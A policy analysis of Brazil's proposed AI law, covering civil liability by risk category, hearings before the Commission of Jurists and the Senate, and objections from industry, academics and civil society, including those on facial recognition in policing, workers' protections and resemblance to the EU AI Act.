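The Commission tied civil liability to the risk categories. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, the provider and operator are strictly liable, so the victim has to show that the system caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. For all other systems, the provider and operator are presumed to be at fault unless they prove otherwise. In either case, they escape liability if they show that they did not supply, use or profit from the system, or that the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event was the sole cause of the harm.

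Recruitment is high-risk, so the applicant would not have to prove that the software firm or the supermarket was negligent. But each company is liable only for its part in the damage. If the firm blamed the supermarket's settings and the supermarket blamed the firm's training data, the applicant might have to work out how much each owed.

The Senate text drops this scheme and applies existing law instead. The consumer code continues to govern harm to consumers, and the Civil Code and special laws govern other cases. When deciding which kind of liability applies, a judge must consider how autonomous and risky the system is and who the parties are. The judge must also reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

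A customer harmed by the supermarket's AI could still rely on the consumer code, which generally makes suppliers strictly liable for defective products and services. The job applicant is not a consumer, and the Civil Code normally requires fault, although it imposes strict liability where a law provides for it or where an activity is inherently risky. The applicant could argue that the program's high-risk status makes its use inherently risky, but would not know in advance whether the judge would agree.

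The Senate's approach has the advantage that compensation does not depend on whether a product appears on a list that may be out of date, and a judge can look at what the system did. For high-risk systems, though, the original text is clearer for victims and insurers before anyone goes to court. The Senate's rule on the burden of proof narrows the difference, because an applicant with no access to the program's code or data would have a strong case for reversing that burden.

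## Objections from industry, academics and civil society

Almost nobody who spoke to the Commission of Jurists on 29 April 2022 opposed grading AI by risk. The speakers disagreed about who should assign the risk levels and how rigidly the law should set them, and these disagreements continued in the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies. Pinheiro is not known to have replied to the bill's critics, but he asked that afternoon's panel on risk two questions, one about work and one about policing. Both subjects later became points of dispute over the Senate text.

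### Industry's case at the hearings

On the panel that Pinheiro moderated with Mariana Valente, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil contrasted driverless vehicles on farms with those on streets. He wanted the risk of each specific use to determine both the duties and who pays for damage. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he pointed out that Brazilian manufacturers use AI as well as develop it, for instance to run factories and supply chains, where the risk is often low. If heavy duties made such tools unaffordable, both developers and users would lose.

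Camargo also worried that inspectors would hurt small suppliers if they treated all of a product's suppliers alike. One product can contain dozens of AI systems from different companies, and a start-up may have contributed very little of it.

The Commission's draft largely met these points. It classifies systems mostly by use, ties liability to risk and makes each company liable only for its own part in the damage. But even low-risk systems remain subject to basic duties, such as preventing discriminatory bias, until they are retired. Samanta Oliveira of ABO2O had suggested on the same panel that the developer of a low-risk system should no longer be responsible for it after explaining it clearly, within the limits of trade secrecy.

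Camargo wanted sectoral regulators to handle specific uses and a central body to set basic rules and coordinate them. He thought the law should define this arrangement. Courts take a long time to settle what a law means, he said, and the uncertainty makes investment more expensive. The original text did not name the central authority, so on this point P&D Brasil had asked for a more definite regulator than the Commission proposed. The SIA in the Senate text is closer to what P&D Brasil requested.

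Some panelists wanted lighter duties, but Rogéria Leoni Cruz of the Albert Einstein hospital asked for rules that would let users understand which information had influenced a result. She also wanted someone to monitor systems for harmful effects and loss of accuracy over time.

Crisleine Yamaji of Febraban, the banking federation, spoke on the next panel, which Pinheiro did not moderate. She supported a risk-based law but feared that a broad definition of AI would cover ordinary software banks had used for years. She also feared that two regulators could punish a bank for the same act. The Senate text only partly addresses that concern, since regulators must take an earlier penalty into account but can still add their own. Commission member Estela Aranha said later that day that exact terminology mattered less than the effects and risks the law was meant to regulate. That is reasonable for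 a legislator, but banks still need to know which of their programs the law covers.

In 2022, the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) was still consulting companies and had no detailed position. Its innovation director, Gianna Sagazio, said AI could help a poor and unequal country overcome its technological backwardness, but warned against rules that would make innovation rigid. She also said it was normal and essential for societies to protect themselves when algorithms fail.

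### Industry's later objections

In October 2023 Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute for competition, consumer and trade studies, told the Senate's temporary committee that the bill graded companies' duties by risk but gave affected persons the same rights at every level of risk (Senado Federal, *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). Her criticism slightly overstates the problem, because the original text limits contestation and human review to decisions with significant effects. The Senate still moved toward her position by reserving the rights to explanation, contestation and human review for high-risk systems.

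However, one of Mattiuzzo's own examples supports the Commission's approach. She explained that an algorithm can find a meaningless correlation, such as the one between Nicolas Cage films and swimming pool drownings, and may discriminate based on a pattern nobody thought to look for. A list of dangerous uses cannot anticipate every such case, which is a good reason to give people rights that do not depend on the list.

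At the same hearing, Patrícia Peck of the iStart institute, which works on digital ethics, agreed that Brazil needed a law but preferred to start with particular sectors. She said that many of the more than 21 countries with some AI regulation had begun by regulating only part of the field, and that rules written for self-driving cars or health algorithms could reflect risk more accurately than general wording. But Yamaji had observed in 2022 that most businesses in Brazil have no sectoral regulator. A purely sectoral approach would leave out the supermarket with the CV program.

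The most detailed industry criticism came in January 2024 from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 member companies. It praised the bill's risk-based approach but argued that a fixed list of high-risk uses regulates both too much and too little. For example, the original text lists the allocation of tasks among workers as high-risk. This would include a company using AI to match volunteers with short assignments outside their normal jobs, which would hardly affect anyone's career.

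CIPL therefore wanted the list to create only a presumption, which a company could rebut by showing that its use was not high-risk. For excessive risk, it proposed letting a company seek the authority's approval for a prohibited use if the benefits substantially outweighed the remaining risks. It also thought that regulators should not add a use to either list based on a single criterion, and that they should consider the drawbacks of not using AI.

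The best reply to the proposed presumption is one Eike Gräf had already made at the June 2022 seminar, that companies should not be able to avoid the rules through the way they classify their systems. The danger is fairly small if a regulator has to accept the rebuttal before launch, but a company that could exempt itself would have an obvious incentive to do so. The Senate kept the list but narrowed several entries, which addresses part of the complaint.

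Two of CIPL's other points seem right, regardless of its funding. The bill's original text requires only the provider to carry out a preliminary assessment, although an operator may use the system for something the provider never intended. It also lists "biometric identification systems" as high-risk without distinguishing between searching for one face among many and checking that the person holding a phone is its owner.

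In December 2024, Brasil de Fato reported that the CNI, Google and Meta were resisting the bill. In an opinion article for the same outlet a few days earlier, the researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins wrote that technology companies said the rules would hold back innovation and business. The platforms particularly opposed duties concerning the content that their automated systems recommend, and the CNI also wanted to remove protections for workers. Valente and Martins campaign for stricter regulation, so their summary is hostile, and the companies' own documents might make a better case. The Commission's general answer was that predictable rules help companies.

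### What academics and civil society objected to

Critics on the other side doubted that companies would assess their own systems honestly. According to Senado Federal, Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, who taught at Data Privacy Brasil and researched impact assessments, told the afternoon panel in April 2022 that some sectors treat an assessment as a checklist, completed more to comply with the law than to prevent harm. She asked for assessments based on people's rights and completed before a product reaches the market.

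The Commission largely adopted her proposal for high-risk systems. But the company still makes the preliminary assessment that decides whether its system is high-risk, and the Senate text apparently makes even that assessment voluntary. The authority can reclassify a system only if it knows about it, which is a good argument for the compulsory assessment that Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants.

An assessor can estimate the likelihood of a known harm, but uncertainty is harder to deal with. Gomes pointed out that both risk and uncertainty include things nobody yet knows. She had no strong preference between three, four or five levels of risk in a law, but thought it important to study real systems in each sector first, because otherwise political debate would produce categories without a technical basis.

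João Paulo Cândia Veiga, a political scientist at the University of São Paulo, added that the companies did not know the answers either. Every week, firms asked his research centre, which the university runs with IBM and the state research foundation, how to reduce the risks of their systems. He proposed a forum in which large companies would report, perhaps annually, on how they collected data, built algorithms and limited bias. Regulators, civil society and the companies themselves would learn from the reports.

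The draft's repeated assessments, updatable list and precautionary rule for irreversible harm deal with part of the uncertainty, but they do not provide the sector-by-sector studies Gomes wanted.

Pinheiro asked the whole panel whether Brazil's circumstances called for its own rules on mass facial recognition in policing. He noted that the EU proposal prohibited it for public security, with exceptions, and mentioned Brazil's long-standing difficulty in promoting respect for fundamental rights while also fighting impunity. He did not say which rules he preferred.

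The answers differed sharply:

- André Lucas Fernandes of IP.rec wanted a ban. His test was whether the harm could be undone, and nobody can give back the time a wrongly arrested person spends in custody.
- Heloisa Estellita, a criminal law professor at FGV in São Paulo, said that a country with a mostly Black or mixed-race population should not use a system that fails to recognise such faces properly. She compared it to distributing a medicine known to kill people with a common gene. She would allow the technology once it worked.
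- Veiga opposed a ban and preferred special rules. He cited police cameras that had reduced crime, but Fernandes objected that he meant body cameras, which restrain the officer, whereas facial recognition puts the public under surveillance.

Sergio Paulo Gallindo of Brasscom, which represents technology companies, suggested a judge's authorisation as a compromise, speaking in a personal capacity. Pedro Hartung of Alana, a children's rights institute, replied that the problem was the reliability of the face matches, which a judge cannot improve. He cited a University of Essex study for a failure rate of about 89%, but did not say whether this meant 89% of the alerts or of all the faces scanned.

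The Commission chose the compromise and added further conditions, and the Senate then widened the exceptions. By December 2024 Fernandes was asking for less than a ban, telling Brasil de Fato that police should use facial recognition only with judicial authorisation and a legal basis.

Fernandes also criticised systems that score people's risk of committing crimes. He cited Compas, a program whose score a Wisconsin judge used in 2013 when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. That week the Senate's committee approved a ban on such crime prediction. But Fernandes thought the bill's controls were only partly sufficient, because senators had taken many uses off the high-risk list and turned binding rules into "good practices". Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, replied in general terms that the new text balanced fundamental rights with the conditions for technological development.

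### Who pressed for the Senate's changes

Valente and Martins, writing in Brasil de Fato, give the fullest account of the negotiations. They write that the committee had failed to vote on an earlier version because of lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and resistance from the right and far right. The federal government had quietly supported the bill, but in late November 2024 it began to favour weaker rules, after the economic ministries and the ministry of industry and commerce joined the talks. Valente and Martins suspect that business groups influenced those ministries but do not prove it.

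Under the text that senators read out on 28 November, simplified duties could also apply to projects "of public interest" and to those that serve industrial policy priorities. A great many AI projects could claim to meet one of these criteria.

The Senate cut most of the rules in the article on workers, including measures to reduce the risk of mass dismissals and a guarantee of human review for automated decisions that affect workers. This was close to what the CNI had wanted. Pinheiro had raised the subject of workers in April 2022, when he asked the labour lawyer Priscila Lauande Rodrigues whether the law needed a principle to protect them that went beyond training them for automation. Rodrigues answered that the risks of management by algorithm were serious enough for a dedicated law. No comment by Pinheiro on the cut is known.

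Business groups did not get everything they wanted. Opponents tried and failed to close the high-risk list, which would have prevented regulators from ever adding new uses. They did get risks to information integrity removed from the criteria for adding uses.

Data Privacy Brasil, a civil society organisation co-directed by Commission member Bruno Bioni, has since asked the Chamber for several additions to the bill in its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). The most far-reaching is a right to object to the use of one's personal data for training AI, whatever the system's risk. Data protection law already contains a right to object, but the organisation says it works badly in practice. Companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta have changed their terms to use people's data by default, and justify this as a "legitimate interest".

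Data Privacy Brasil also wants a legal definition of vulnerable groups. It would require AI for national defence, which the bill exempts, to respect due process and the bill's principles. It would also remove sectoral regulators' power to set the procedure for impact assessments, which is almost the opposite of what P&D Brasil asked for in 2022. The last known positions of the CNI and the platforms date from the Senate negotiations.

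### A fixed list or case-by-case judgement

Gallindo told the Commission that a law could reasonably name some dangerous activities but should not rigidly separate high from low risk, because the distinction would depend on how the technology developed. CIPL later based its proposed presumption on much the same view. Defenders of a list answer that companies and affected people need to know in advance which rules apply, and that companies have an interest in being classified as low risk.

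The evidence on both sides consists mostly of examples. The volunteer scheme shows that a list can be too broad, but not how often this happens. A useful test would compare how the bill's list classifies a few hundred systems already in use in Brazil with independent experts' assessments of each system. CIPL's case would be much stronger if the list wrongly included many harmless systems, and the critics of self-classification would be right if companies' own assessments missed many dangerous ones. Maria Cecília Gomes's sectoral studies could have supplied much of this information, but no such comparison is known.

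### Duties before or after harm

Gallindo argued that advanced countries legislate late to encourage innovation. He wanted regulation to be "surgical" and to come, as far as possible, after a technology had matured and the need for rules had become clear.

Aranha answered him, drawing on Julia Black, a scholar of regulation. When harm falls on individuals and money can compensate for it, it is often enough to make the company pay after the harm occurs. Threats to life justify duties in advance, such as licensing and monitoring. If the harm affects society as a whole and nobody can repair it, as with some uses of AI in public security, a ban may be necessary.

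Gallindo said this fitted his view and compared hydroelectric with nuclear power, which both produce electricity but need very different rules. Aranha agreed. So their disagreement is narrower than their opening positions suggested. They differ on which uses of AI resemble nuclear power and on what to do about uses that nobody has yet classified.

Ana Frazão, who chaired the afternoon panel, said that legislators who act early lack information, but if they wait, the damage may be irreversible and the technology hard to control. AI also remains in use while they wait. Veiga cited a survey, presented by Manoel Galdino of the organisation Transparência Brasil, in which 28 of 44 public bodies using AI had tools that made decisions.

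P&D Brasil told the hearing that its members had invested almost R$1 billion in research and development in 2020, but did not say how much of that money might go to complying with new duties. Trials in the bill's regulatory sandbox could measure those costs, and incident reports could show how much harm occurs. Such data might largely settle the argument over reversible harms, but not irreversible ones, because collecting it would mean allowing the harm to happen. Congress therefore has to decide how much risk of irreversible harm is tolerable.

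### Whether the bill copies Europe

Mattiuzzo, a critic of the bill, gave some of the best evidence that it does not simply copy the EU proposal. According to Senado Federal, she told the Senate's committee in 2023 that the bill shared the EU proposal's risk-based logic, but that she knew of no other country that had created specific rights for people affected by AI. When the Senate later limited the right to an explanation to high-risk systems, in line with her criticism, it brought the bill closer to the EU AI Act.

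Industry disagrees about whether the bill is too similar to foreign laws. Gallindo thought that the EU's centralised approach reflected the structure of the Union, and he recommended combining the EU's limits on the state with the American reliance on existing agencies. CIPL, by contrast, objected that the original text describes the companies involved in AI differently from other countries' laws, and it wanted Brazil to use international definitions.

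In March 2022, Pinheiro advised learning from Brazil's own internet and data protection laws. His advice is relevant to this question, but he gave it before there was a draft, so it is not a defence of the bill.

A comparison of the texts shows that the Commission borrowed mainly the risk categories and much of the high-risk list. It does not show whether the borrowed parts suit Brazil, which is a more important question. The most useful evidence would be how the European rules work in practice, but the EU's duties for uses such as recruitment may not apply until December 2027.
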